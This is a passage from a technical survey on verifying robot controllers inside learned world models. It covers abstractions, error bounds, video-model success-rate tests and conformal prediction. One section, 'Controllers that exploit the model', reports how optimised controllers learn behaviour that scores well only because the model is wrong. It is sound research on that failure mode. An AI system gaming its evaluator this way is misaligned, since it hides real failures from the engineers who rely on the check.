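where γ is any probability distribution over the next cell c′ that respects the intervals. The minimum assumes an adversary who always chooses the worst permitted distribution. Replacing it with a maximum gives the upper bound. If the abstraction also offers a choice of actions, the software can select the action with the best lower bound.

### Adding the automaton

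A cell shows where the robot is, but only the specification's automaton tracks whether the robot still has to slow down for a worker it came near earlier. Engineers therefore form a product, whose states are pairs of a cell and an automaton state, such as "1.0–1.2 m at 0.6–0.7 m/s, Waiting". When the robot moves to a new cell, the predicates that hold there determine the automaton's next state. The probability of satisfying the whole specification is then the probability of ending in an accepting pair, which the same backward calculation bounds.

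Deadlines enlarge the product because the automaton has to count steps. At 50 steps per second, a one-second deadline needs 50 waiting states, so 10,000 cells would give about half a million pairs of cells and automaton states to examine.

Automata can also guide reachability analysis. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers a drone that must deliver to one place and then another, without flying over certain buildings until it has finished. The algorithm uses an automaton to break the task into stages, each of which reaches one region and avoids others. It then uses reachable sets to look for a sequence of trained controllers that completes every stage from every allowed start state, assuming disturbances are bounded.

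### Neural dynamics with two to five variables

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) applies finite abstraction to learned dynamics. Its models are feed-forward networks plus Gaussian noise, with a separate network for each available controller. Within each cell, software bounds the network between two linear functions, which limits where the mean of the next state can lie. The Gaussian formula then gives the transition bounds, as in the warehouse example.

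The software begins with large cells and splits those that contribute most to the uncertainty. In one experiment, a car had to pass an obstacle and reach a destination. Cells around the obstacle's corners became small while others stayed large, so the final abstraction had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

| State variables | Hidden layers × units | Final cells | Equivalent cells per dimension | Time |
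| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 39 | 65 s |
| 3 (car) | 4 × 50 | about 10,000 | 22 | 36 min |
| 5 | 5 × 100 | about 15,000 | 7 | 2 h |

The fourth column gives the number of divisions each variable would have if the cells formed an even grid. It falls from 39 to 7, so the five-variable result uses a much coarser division. This coarser division was possible partly because three of the five variables ranged only from −0.4 to 0.4, less than four standard deviations of the one-step noise.

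For the car, Adams and colleagues required a probability of 0.95. A start cell passed if its lower bound was at least 0.95, failed if its upper bound was below that, and was otherwise undecided. For a large part of the domain in the five-variable experiment, the bounds showed that runs almost always or almost never satisfied the specification. All this ran on a laptop processor. A master's thesis by ten Voorde (2024), *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, applies the same method to a system with four state variables and three stabilising controllers.

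### Aircraft collision avoidance

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) found that cell size can determine whether a bound is useful. They studied a collision avoidance system for aircraft, whose controller is a set of small neural networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or do neither. The dynamics are simple equations written by hand, with random accelerations for both aircraft. The specification concerns near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

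For each cell, a verification tool determines which pieces of advice the network could give somewhere inside it. The calculation then assumes the worst of these, and also that each random acceleration leads to the worst cell it could reach. The following upper bounds come from a reduced problem in which the other aircraft always starts by descending at 90 feet per second:

| Cells (millions) | Time (s) | Upper bound on probability of a near collision |
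| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 | 157 | 1.0 |
| 0.69 | 218 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 | 565 | 0.372 |
| 8.9 | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| 12 | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

The controller and the dynamics are the same in every row. Changing only the cells reduced the bound from a useless 100% to less than 3%.

The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. It gave an upper bound of 0.0605 for encounters that begin 40 s before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. This bound covers the worst start in the range, with both aircraft descending fast and the second about 660 feet below the first. The dynamics are also pessimistic, since the first aircraft accelerates against the advice 20% of the time. Random simulations gave lower probabilities, as expected if the bound is sound. The analysis also exposed an error in how the team had generated the controller.

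### Tighter bounds from the same cells

Loose bounds can also be tightened without using smaller cells. An IMDP gives each next cell its own probability interval, which permits combinations of probabilities that the real model cannot produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) illustrates this with six cells in a row and noise divided into five equally likely ranges. The first range leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6.

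Two ranges of noise can lead to cell 2, so its probability interval runs from 0 to 0.4. Cell 3 has the same interval. If both cells were unsafe, the IMDP would give an upper bound of 0.8 on the probability of entering them, but the true limit is 0.6 because only the first three ranges of noise can lead there. If cells 5 and 6 were the goal, the IMDP would give a lower bound of 0 on the probability of reaching them, but the true probability is at least 0.2 because the last range of noise has probability 0.2 and always leads to one of the two.

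Gracia and Lahijanian avoid this with a set-valued model. It assigns probability 0.2 to each pair of cells and lets the adversary choose only within the pair. They prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than those of an IMDP with the same division of states and noise. The calculation doesn't require linear programming, though storing the sets takes more memory. Tighter bounds allow larger cells for the same precision, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

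### Uncertain weights and camera images

Adams and colleagues treat the network's weights as known. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, which reflects how well the training data determine them. In 2021, Wicker and colleagues worked on certifying repeated predictions by such networks. Adams and colleagues group this work with methods limited to simple safety properties.

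The argument that Besset and colleagues use for physical parameters also works for weights, provided the weights stay fixed during each rollout. Engineers choose a range for every weight and prove the specification for all combinations within the ranges. The probability that all the weights fall in their ranges is then a lower bound on the probability that the model satisfies the specification. When there are many weights, this bound is low unless the ranges are wide. If a network has 1,000 independent Gaussian weights and each range covers 99% of its distribution, the probability that all of them fall inside is 0.004%. To reach 95%, each range must extend about four standard deviations either side of the mean, and the proof must then cover the very large set of networks whose weights lie in those ranges.

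Image inputs cause a similar problem. Katz and colleagues warn that their method will not scale well to controllers that take images. Even a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels has 128 inputs, and dividing each into ten brightness levels gives 10¹²⁸ cells.

One workaround, which researchers have tried on an aircraft that taxies by camera, replaces the camera with a generative network. The network generates an image from the aircraft's sideways offset and heading, plus a few numbers that describe other variation in the scene. Engineers connect its output to the controller's input and verify the two as a single network from physical state to steering command. Dividing the ranges of two physical variables and two scene variables into ten parts each gives only 10,000 cells. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce from the chosen range of scene variables, which may exclude,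 for example, a wet runway at dusk.

### Why large latent and video models remain out of reach

A model with d state variables needs 10^d cells if each dimension is divided into ten. Five variables need 100,000 cells and ten need ten billion, which is over 800 times as many as the largest division that Katz and colleagues report for their reduced problem. Selective splitting gave that division about a twentieth of the cells in a uniform grid, but the same reduction would still leave 500 million cells for ten variables. The table of transition bounds grows even faster, because it may need an entry for every pair of cells. The smaller of the two video models that StressDream steered has 57,600 noise values for a single video.

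Reachability analysis needs no grid, but it has to bound the whole network at every step. Each five-variable network that Adams and colleagues verified has about 41,000 weights, counting its connections, and the lunar lander controller has a few thousand. LeWorldModel is far larger, with 15 million parameters. The transformer in DINO-WM adds another difficulty because it multiplies features by one another, which the piecewise-linear encoding of Hosseini and colleagues cannot represent exactly. Dreamer samples from discrete codes, which adds branches. With 32 codes of 32 possible values each, a single step would have about 10⁴⁸ possible outcomes.

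Latent states also create a problem for both approaches. A box around a set of latent vectors usually contains many that correspond to no image. The proof must cover these too, and a probe trained on real images may return any distance for them, including an unsafe one. The tool would then fail to prove the rule because of vectors that never occur in a rollout. A tighter enclosure would have to follow the shape of the set of plausible latent states, and nobody has described that shape mathematically.

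The work from 2025 and 2026 reduces the computation needed for verification only within these limits. In a task with several agents, the verification times reported by Hosseini and colleagues grew almost exponentially over nine steps, even for controllers with just two recurrent layers of eight units.

Engineers who need a proof today would do better to train a small model that predicts a few physical variables, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the worker. The proof would cover only the small model. To extend it to a video model of the same aisle, they would have to bound how far the two models' predictions can differ.

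## How errors in the world model change the verdict

Pass rates, counterexamples and proofs describe the controller inside the model. How well they apply to the warehouse depends on the model error, the difference between what the world model predicts and what the real system does. Even a tiny error at each step can greatly change the satisfaction probability over a long run.

### How one-step errors accumulate

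The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the model gives a 3% probability to the worker stepping forward in the next half second, and the true probability is 5%. The distance between the predicted and true distributions is then at least 0.02. Let e be an upper bound on this distance that holds in every situation and for every command.

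If two distributions are at most e apart, it is possible to draw a pair of next states, one from each, that are identical with probability at least 1 − e. Imagine the model and the real warehouse starting from the same state and drawing their next states in such pairs. As long as the two trajectories agree, the controller receives the same inputs and issues the same commands. After T steps they still agree with probability at least (1 − e)^T, and identical trajectories get the same verdict. The satisfaction probabilities in the model and in reality therefore obey

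|p_model − p_real| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T

| One-step error e | 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.63 | over 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

The warehouse operator accepts a violation probability of 0.001. An e of 0.0002 is enough to use up that allowance over the five steps of the example rollout, and an e of 0.00001 is enough over 100 steps, even if someone has proved that no rollout of the model violates the requirement.

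No tighter bound follows from e and T alone. Suppose the model omits forklifts, and in the real aisle a forklift cuts across with probability e at each step and causes a violation. Every rollout in the model passes, while the real robot completes T steps without a violation with probability (1 − e)^T. The two pass probabilities differ by 1 − (1 − e)^T, which is exactly the bound.

### Why e is hard to measure

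The limit e has to hold in every situation, including those that never appear in the recordings. An average error can be used instead, because the two satisfaction probabilities differ by at most the sum, over all steps, of the average one-step error in the situations that the controller reaches. That average is specific to the controller, so a new controller that takes a different route needs a new measurement.

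A recording also shows only one outcome for each situation. Engineers can't return a worker to the same position with the same intentions a hundred times to see how often he steps forward. To estimate that frequency, they have to pool similar situations, and the estimate depends on which situations they count as similar.

A world model's error can vary widely between settings. In *BridgeV2W*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the robot arm's outline in generated and real frames, dividing the area where the two outlines overlap by the total area they cover. Their video model scored 62% in familiar scenes, 55% from new camera positions and 44% in new scenes.

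The error also grows over time. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) had their video model continue ten recordings for 61 to 105 seconds, using the recorded commands and its own earlier frames. For a version trained on short clips, the typical squared pixel error was about 68 times larger in the last 32 frames of a run than in the first 32. Training on whole episodes, with a memory that keeps the first frame, a sparse selection of older frames and all the recent ones, cut this ratio to about four. Pixel errors and outlines do not measure total variation distance, but these results make it implausible that a single small e describes a video model everywhere.

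### Why the bound is often pessimistic

Even when engineers can calculate the total variation distance, it may be large for a good model. Suppose the model predicts the next distance to the worker as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and its only error is that the mean is 1 cm too high. The total variation distance is about 0.02, and the bound for 100 steps is 0.87. If the model instead predicts a single value with no noise, an error of one millimetre makes e equal to 1 and the bound useless.

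The bound treats any difference between two trajectories as a changed verdict, even though a robot that passes the worker 1 cm closer than predicted will nearly always get the same verdict.

Robustness values handle small errors better. Suppose each prediction is off by at most d, and a difference between two states grows by a factor of at most L per step once the controller has reacted to it. After T steps, the predicted and real trajectories differ by at most

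d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

With d = 1 cm and L = 1.5, this is 13 cm after five steps, well inside the example rollout's 40 cm margin on the distance rule, but 13 m after 16 steps. If the controller corrects deviations, so that L is 0.9, the difference never exceeds 10 cm, however long the run. With a stable controller, the length of the run can therefore matter much less than the basic bound suggests.

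This calculation covers errors of a centimetre, but not a forklift missing from the model. Engineers can combine the two approaches by defining e as the probability that a prediction is off by more than d. They then count only the rollouts whose margin exceeds the accumulated small errors, and subtract 1 − (1 − e)^T from the satisfaction probability to account for larger errors. Errors in reading the predicates add to both.

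### Guarantees for latent models

A latent model predicts codes, so its error also depends on the encoder. The encoder may give two different situations the same code, which does no harm if they behave alike. The formal term for behaving alike is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if the same predicates hold in both and every action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. Merging bisimilar states does not change the probability of any LTL formula.

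Learned codes rarely satisfy bisimulation exactly, so bisimulation metrics give a distance instead of a yes-or-no answer. Florent Delgrange explains that this distance bounds the differences in transition probabilities and rewards. In 2022, Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez showed how to use recorded transitions to estimate the error of a latent model with finitely many codes, and what that error implies for verification.

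When the controller acts in a given situation, the real system moves to a new state, which the encoder turns into a code. Let λ be the total variation distance between the distribution of this code and the one the latent model predicts, averaged over the situations the controller visits in the long run. The guarantee concerns discounted properties, in which an event k steps ahead has weight γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. Discounting in this way is equivalent to stopping the run after each step with probability 1 − γ.

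Let D be the average difference between the discounted satisfaction probabilities in the model and in reality. One step ahead, part of the difference comes from the prediction, which contributes at most λ. The rest comes from differences that arise later, and these average D again because the controller keeps visiting the same mix of situations. Both parts count γ times as much, so D ≤ γ(λ + D), which gives

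D ≤ γλ / (1 − γ)

With λ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, which gives an average run of 100 steps, D is at most 0.099. The basic bound gave 0.095 for 100 steps, so averaging does not slow the accumulation of errors. The advantage is that engineers can use data to find an upper limit on λ.

For each recorded transition, the software takes the probability that the model assigned to the code that actually came next and subtracts it from 1. The mean of these numbers is an upper bound on λ, apart from sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.5 million independent transitions keep the sampling error below 0.001 with 95% confidence.

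This limit can be very loose. If a worker steps left or right with equal probability and the model predicts exactly that, λ is 0, but every transition contributes 0.5 to the estimate. For a latent space like Dreamer's, with about 10⁴⁸ possible codes, even an excellent model would seldom give a high probability to the code that followed. The method therefore suits small latent spaces in a nearly deterministic world.

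D is also an average, so if a start situation makes up 1% of what the controller visits, the difference for runs from that start could be 100 times D. Discounting also changes the requirement, because with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 1,000 counts about 0.00004 times as much as one at the start. Delgrange still favours discounted logics, because learning to satisfy ordinary LTL objectives is intractable in general, while some discounted objectives can be learned from a limited number of samples and keep much of LTL's expressiveness.

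### Updating the guarantee during learning

A guarantee measured once can stop holding when the controller changes. Delgrange criticizes current estimates of abstraction error for being conservative and for often assuming a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. Neither assumption holds while the controller is still learning.

In 2026 he proposed recomputing the guarantee as the agent learns. The agent would estimate the error separately in each region of the environment and pass the estimates to the verifier and planner, which would use them to limit how far ahead the agent plans and how many rollouts it runs in that region. If the margin by which the controller meets its specification became too small, the verifier could reject the latest update, request more data from the critical region or have the model refined.

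In the warehouse, this proposal might catch the shortcut with the unseen forklifts. The agent has hardly any data from there, so the verifier would mark the route as uncertified. But the proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and it needs a local error estimate that is reliable where data are scarce.

A 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues shows that one can recover an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that can achieve a wide range of many-step goals, written in a simple part of LTL. The error in the recovered probabilities shrinks as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully. It also describes the model implicit in the agent's own behaviour, so it gives no value of e for a separately trained simulator.

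### How well video models predict success rates

Nobody has a useful limit on e for a large video model, so researchers compare success rates in the model with those in a reference environment. Besides the models of Davies and Chen, one recent test used the model that Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, trained on a robot's unsupervised play. The tests differ in ways that a correlation coefficient does not reveal:

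| Test | Controllers | Reference | Commands the model receives | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davies and colleagues | 8 | Physics simulator, same 300 start states | Responses to generated frames | 0.99 |
| Yin and colleagues | 18 | Real robot, 20 runs each | Responses to generated frames | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Real robots, same 90 sessions | Recorded in the real runs | 0.98 |
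| Chen and colleagues | 3, on four tasks | Real robot | Responses to generated frames | 0.84 |

PrimeSim came closest to predicting the success rates themselves. Davies and colleagues chose eight controllers whose success rates in the physics simulator ranged from 29% to 85%. PrimeSim ranked them in the correct order, and its success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. A publicly available video model, fine-tuned on the same family of tasks, was off by 8.3 points on average. It underrated the three best controllers by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Underrating a controller is less dangerous than overrating it, but it could lead engineers to discard their best one.

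These gaps are differences between totals, so errors on individual runs can cancel out. If a model wrongly passed 30 of the 300 runs and wrongly failed another 30, its success rate would still be correct. The scoring could also wrongly pass runs, because it counted a run as successful if a classifier detected success in any frame. One false positive was therefore enough, as with any "eventually" formula.

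PrimeSim's results on a separate benchmark also suggest that a model can predict success rates well without getting the physics right. It had the best scores of the six models tested, with 85.7 for not inventing contact unsupported by the robot's motion, but only 37.1 for reproducing how the robot and object move during pushes, pulls, drops and similar interactions. Davies and colleagues stress that all their closed-loop evidence comes from simulation, and that it remains open whether PrimeSim could play the same role for a physical robot.

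Yin and colleagues tested 18 controllers on a physical robot. The controllers were trained on demonstrations of varying quality and quantity, and they handled small objects, blocks and a towel. Each ran 20 times on the robot and 50 times in the model. If a controller succeeds in 10 of its 20 real runs, the 95% interval for its real success rate is 27% to 73%, so even a perfect model would not have achieved a correlation of 1. The correlation of 0.88 is therefore better than it looks next to the 0.99 from a simulator.

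### Why models overestimate success

PlayWorld mainly tested what a video model should learn from. Usually, people steer the robot through successful demonstrations. Yin and colleagues instead had a vision-language model propose tasks and a general-purpose controller attempt them for up to eight hours without supervision. The controller often failed, so the recordings contained many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

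They then compared generated frames with real ones, using a measure of perceived difference on which lower is better. With six hours of data from either source, the models predicted successful runs almost equally well, scoring 0.084 when trained on demonstrations and 0.082 when trained on play. Play data gave better predictions of missed grasps, with a score of 0.066 compared with 0.080 for demonstrations. The most common fault of the models trained on human data was "hallucinated success", in which the robot fails in reality but succeeds in the video.

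Chen and colleagues also found that their model sometimes predicted higher success rates than the real robot achieved, which they attribute to training mainly on successful expert demonstrations. When a controller's command is slightly wrong, the model tends to predict that the task will succeed anyway. This is the worst kind of error for a safety check because it hides the failures the check is supposed to find.

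Their correlation also varied by task, from 0.66 for putting a bottle on a plate to 0.98 for closing a drawer. If each of these figures was calculated from one success rate for each of the three controllers, it means little, because three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation of 0.94 or more about one time in nine.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* addresses the shortage of failures without collecting any. Its training method alters the commands from successful recordings, for instance by closing the gripper too late, and has the model generate several possible outcomes. One scoring program then rewards videos in which the arm follows the altered commands, and another rewards physical plausibility. When plausibility was the only reward, the model tended to generate almost motionless scenes, which are physically plausible but don't follow the commands.

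Using recorded commands probably helped that paper reach a correlation of 0.98, because the commands contain information about what happened in the real run. If the robot dropped a cup and reached down for it, the recorded commands include the second reach, which both the video model and the judge can detect. No such recording exists when testing a new controller.

### Google DeepMind's safety tests

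Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used a video model to test safety directly in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team adapted Veo, Google's video generator, to follow robot commands, and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a controller on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The team also edited images of real scenes, for example by adding unfamiliar objects, and searched the resulting videos for behaviour that would break safety constraints.

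A video model suits this task because editing an image is much cheaper and safer than arranging a dangerous scene around a real robot, and one convincing video of unsafe behaviour gives engineers a case to reproduce. But people select the scenes, so the search, like falsification, can find unsafe behaviour but does not estimate how often the controller would be unsafe. Yin and colleagues add that evaluations like this one have largely involved tasks with little contact and focused on whether the robot follows instructions. They consider it much harder to predict the effect of small errors in timing, position or force.

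### Why a high correlation does not bound a violation probability

A correlation describes a group of controllers, while a safety claim concerns one. Suppose engineers compare five controllers on the warehouse requirement:

| Controller | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True violation probability (%) | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Violation probability in the model (%) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

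Controller A, the only one anybody would consider using, violates the requirement five times as often as the operator allows, and the model misses every one of these violations. The correlation is still 0.9999 because the large differences among the bad controllers determine it almost entirely.

A consistent bias, like that of *DreamTrue*'s baseline, doesn't lower the correlation between estimated and true violation probabilities. If a model's estimates are exactly half the true probabilities, the correlation is 1, but verification using that model would approve a controller that fails at twice the permitted rate.

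The average gap is more informative than the correlation, but gaps of 2.8 points in PrimeSim and seven points in *DreamTrue* are far too large for checking a limit of 0.1%. PrimeSim's largest error, 7.0 points, is only the largest of eight observed gaps, so the error for the next controller could be larger.

All these tests measure task success, not safety. A robot can deliver its package after passing 20 cm from a worker, and a robot that stops for a worker may miss its deadline. A model could predict both outcomes correctly and still get the distance wrong. To check the model on safety, engineers have to compare its verdicts on the safety requirement with those from real runs, preferably run by run and for the controller they intend to use. They can then use these comparisons to correct the model's estimate.

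### Controllers that exploit the model

When engineers use the same model to train the controller or choose among candidates, as well as to verify the result, the model's errors can affect which controller they end up with. Optimisation favours behaviour that scores well in the model, including behaviour that does so only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate controllers, each of which breaks the requirement in 2% of real runs. Each controller has an independent 1% chance that a flaw in the model hides all its violations; otherwise, the model reproduces them. Picking a controller at random would give a 1% chance of choosing one with hidden violations, but the engineer picks the one with the fewest violations in the model. The chance that at least one candidate has hidden violations is 99.996%, and with enough rollouts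 such a candidate will rank first.

She then verifies her choice with 2,995 fresh rollouts in the same model, finds no violation and concludes with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 0.001. This is correct for the model, but the probability in the warehouse is still 2%. More rollouts would only make her more confident. An exhaustive proof would have the same defect, because it would also count the flawed predictions as safe.

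Optimising a controller in the model changes the situations in which e, the error in the bound, matters. Suppose the model is perfect except in the shortcut, where it is completely wrong, and the shortcut accounts for one in a thousand recorded steps. The average error on the recordings is 0.001. If the shortcut saves time, a controller trained in the model will use it on every trip, so the errors will affect every run. In general, if the new controller encounters some situations up to C times as often as they appear in the recordings, the model's average error on its runs can be up to C times the measured error. Engineers can't calculate C for situations missing from the recordings.

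Yin and colleagues observed controllers exploiting world-model errors in experiments with a real robot. They started with controllers trained on only five to ten demonstrations, improved them by reinforcement learning inside a video model, and tested each version in 20 real runs. Training in the PlayWorld video model raised real success rates by up to 65%. Training in a model based on human demonstrations helped less and became unstable. The controller began to exploit failures that the model did not predict, and its real success rate fell.

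They also found that, in several runs with the weaker models, the controller often performed well on the robot despite having learned actions that scored well in the model but made no sense in reality. They suggest that these actions had little effect because the controller was exploiting situations that never occur under real physics. Long training did more harm, even when the model's errors were small. Slight errors in depth or contact shift the boundary between success and failure, and the controller gradually learns actions that succeed in the model but fail on the robot. They recommend using real runs to decide when to stop training early, or keeping the controller close to its original version.

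PrimeSim showed no exploitation in a shorter test. After 200 training steps in the model, the controller's success rate in the physics simulator had risen from 61.7% to 73.2%. The model's estimates were slightly too low both times, at 60.1% and 71.9%. This is good evidence that moderate optimisation need not produce a large bias. But Davies and colleagues deliberately kept the training short, and the controller still failed in more than a quarter of its runs, so it had many real faults left to correct. As those run out, the optimiser should become more likely to exploit the model's errors. The comparison also could not have detected a bias of a tenth of a percentage point, the warehouse operator's entire allowance.

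One precaution is to verify the controller in a world model that was not used to train it. This helps against accidental flaws, such as a patch of wall that one network represents as open floor, because another network is unlikely to make the same error. It does not help much when both networks learned from the same recordings and the error comes from something missing in them, such as forklifts.

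Delgrange points to a stricter approach called safe policy improvement. Its algorithms keep a set of all the models consistent with the data, and accept a new controller only if it improves on the old one in every model in the set. Suppose the recordings contain three trips through the shortcut, none of which met a forklift. If forklifts crossed on a third of all trips, three clear trips in a row would still happen 30% of the time. The set therefore includes models with that many forklifts, and the algorithm rejects the shortcut until the robot has more data. These methods have so far worked mainly in small environments with a finite list of states, and they need a lot of data even there.

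## Calibrating predictions against real trajectories

Engineers can use a world model's recorded prediction errors from past runs to bound its likely error on the next one. Conformal prediction, which Kapoor and colleagues used to set thresholds for embeddings, can compute such a bound, for instance on the error in a predicted robustness value. The method treats the model as a black box, so it works the same way for a two-variable network and a video generator.

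### A bound from nine real runs

Suppose engineers record nine real approaches to a worker and keep them out of the model's training data. At 1.0 s into each approach, the model predicts the rest of the run. The engineers later subtract the smallest distance the robot really kept from the smallest distance the model predicted. A positive error means the model was too optimistic. In order of size, the errors are:

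| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error (m) | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

As with the embedding thresholds, the bound for probability 1 − δ is the error with rank (1 − δ)(K + 1), rounded up, where K is the number of runs. For 80%, the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the bound is 0.14 m. If the model predicts a smallest distance of 0.9 m in the tenth run, the real smallest distance will be at least 0.76 m with probability 80%.

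If the tenth run comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds the eighth-smallest of the original nine errors only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens with probability 2/10.

A bad model makes the bound larger but doesn't invalidate it. Requiring a higher probability also makes the bound larger. At 90%, the bound is the largest of the engineers' nine errors, 0.31 m. At 95%, they would need a tenth error, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound at probability 1 − δ requires at least (1 − δ)/δ runs, which is 19 for 95% and 999 for the warehouse operator's 99.9%.

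### What the guarantee averages over

The argument assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under unchanged conditions satisfy this assumption. The engineers compute a single error per run because errors from successive steps of the same run are not exchangeable. Retraining the controller after calibration or fine-tuning the model on the nine runs breaks the assumption.

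The 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine runs the engineers could have recorded. A set that happens to have small errors gives a bound that is too tight. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that, if the errors have a continuous distribution, the probability that a given set's bound holds follows a beta distribution around the target. With nine runs and a target of 80%, about one set in five gives a bound that holds less than 70% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the standard deviation of this probability shrinks to 1.3 percentage points.

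Engineers calibrate once, so they would prefer a guarantee for the particular calibration set they drew. This requires a second probability, β, of drawing a misleading set. One version uses Hoeffding's inequality to raise the required quantile from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)). With K = 1,000 runs, 95% coverage and 95% confidence, the engineers would take the 990th smallest error instead of the 951st. An exact binomial calculation allows the 962nd.

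For the warehouse operator's limit, 999 runs satisfy the average guarantee, but there is a 37% chance that the bound from those runs will hold less than 99.9% of the time. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 2,995 runs, the same number as for a test with no violations, because both calculations use the probability that every run misses the worst 0.1% of cases. The earlier test used rollouts, which are easy to generate, but these runs must be real.

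The guarantee also averages over situations. If 4% of approaches happen in crowded aisles and the model's predictions are far too optimistic in all of them, a 95% bound can still be valid. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage in every individual situation. Dividing each error by an estimate of how hard that situation is to predict partly addresses this, because it gives a wider bound in crowded aisles and a narrower one elsewhere.

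### The robustness of a new run

Engineers can verify a controller before deployment without using predictions. They run it K times, compute each run's robustness value ρ, and apply the same procedure to −ρ to get a value that the next run's robustness will reach with probability 1 − δ. If this value is positive, the next run satisfies the specification with at least that probability, and the value gives the margin.

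In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. A neural network pushes the cart left or right, and each run starts from a random state close to upright. For 228 steps, the pole's angle must stay within 0.2 and the cart's position within 4.5. They calibrated with sets of 100, 300 and 500 runs, repeating the calibration 500 times for each set size, and checked each 95% bound on a fresh run. The bound held in 95.0%, 95.6% and 95.2% of the repetitions, respectively.

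The bound on robustness averaged about 0.113, which means the pole's angle stayed within 0.087, or about 5 degrees if the angles are in radians. Calibration and test runs came from the same simulator, so exchangeability held by construction. The study confirms that the method works when exchangeability holds, but it provides no evidence about a physical cart.

### Predicting the rest of a run

A controller that satisfies the requirement with probability 99.9% will still violate it in some runs, and a monitor on the robot might detect such a run before the violation. In predictive run-time verification, the monitor observes the run so far, predicts the rest, and evaluates the formula on the combined trajectory.

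*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives two ways to account for prediction error. The direct method calibrates the predicted robustness value minus the true one, as in the nine-run example. The monitor clears the run if the predicted value exceeds the calibrated error, C.

The second method, called indirect, bounds the error in every predicted state and then computes the lowest robustness value that those bounds allow. Suppose a monitor at 1.0 s predicts the remaining distances and speeds of the original warehouse rollout, and calibration limits every distance error to 0.1 m and every speed error to 0.15 m/s. The distance rule keeps a margin of at least 0.3 m. But the actual speed at 2.0 s could be 0.55 m/s instead of the predicted 0.4 m/s, so the slowing rule could fail by 0.05 m/s. The controller should then brake harder.

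This information comes at a cost. To make all the bounds hold together, the method divides δ by the number of predicted steps:

| | Direct | Indirect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated error | Robustness value | Every predicted state |
| Minimum runs for 95% over 200 steps | 19 | 3,999 |
| If the formula changes | Recalibrate from the stored runs | Keep the same bounds |
| Shows which rule may fail, and when | No | Yes |

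A later version avoids the division. It scales the error at each step by its typical size, takes the largest scaled error in each run, and calibrates that single number, so 19 runs are again enough for a finite bound.

In the paper's first experiment, a recurrent network predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 for two seconds, and the specification required the aircraft to stay above 750 m. With 5,680 calibration runs and a target of 95%, the direct bound held in 96 of 100 test runs. The indirect method gave lower robustness estimates. With both methods, every test run that the monitor cleared satisfied the specification.

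The second experiment used two lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA. Lindemann and colleagues had only 200 calibration runs for each controller, too few for the indirect method. One specification required the car to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre after the first 10 seconds. The other required it to correct any deviation of 1.25 or more within 5 seconds, then keep the deviation below 1.25 for another 5 seconds. The direct bounds held in 95, 95, 98 and 92 of 100 test runs across the four combinations of controller and specification, which is about the variation expected by chance around 95%. The same network served both specifications without retraining.

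Under the theorem, a run satisfies the specification with probability 95% if its predicted value exceeds C. According to the paper, this probability is unconditional, which means that at most 5% of all runs will be both cleared and unsafe. If the monitor clears only one run in five, up to a quarter of the cleared runs could violate the specification. Engineers can estimate the violation rate among cleared runs by fixing the monitor's threshold in advance and counting the violations among the cleared runs in a separate set.

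Each bound applies to a prediction made at one chosen moment, so repeated checks increase the risk of error. If each of five checks in a run has a 5% chance of an over-optimistic prediction, up to 25% of runs could include one. Calibrating on the largest error across the five checks limits the share of such runs to 5%.

### Error bands for surrogate models

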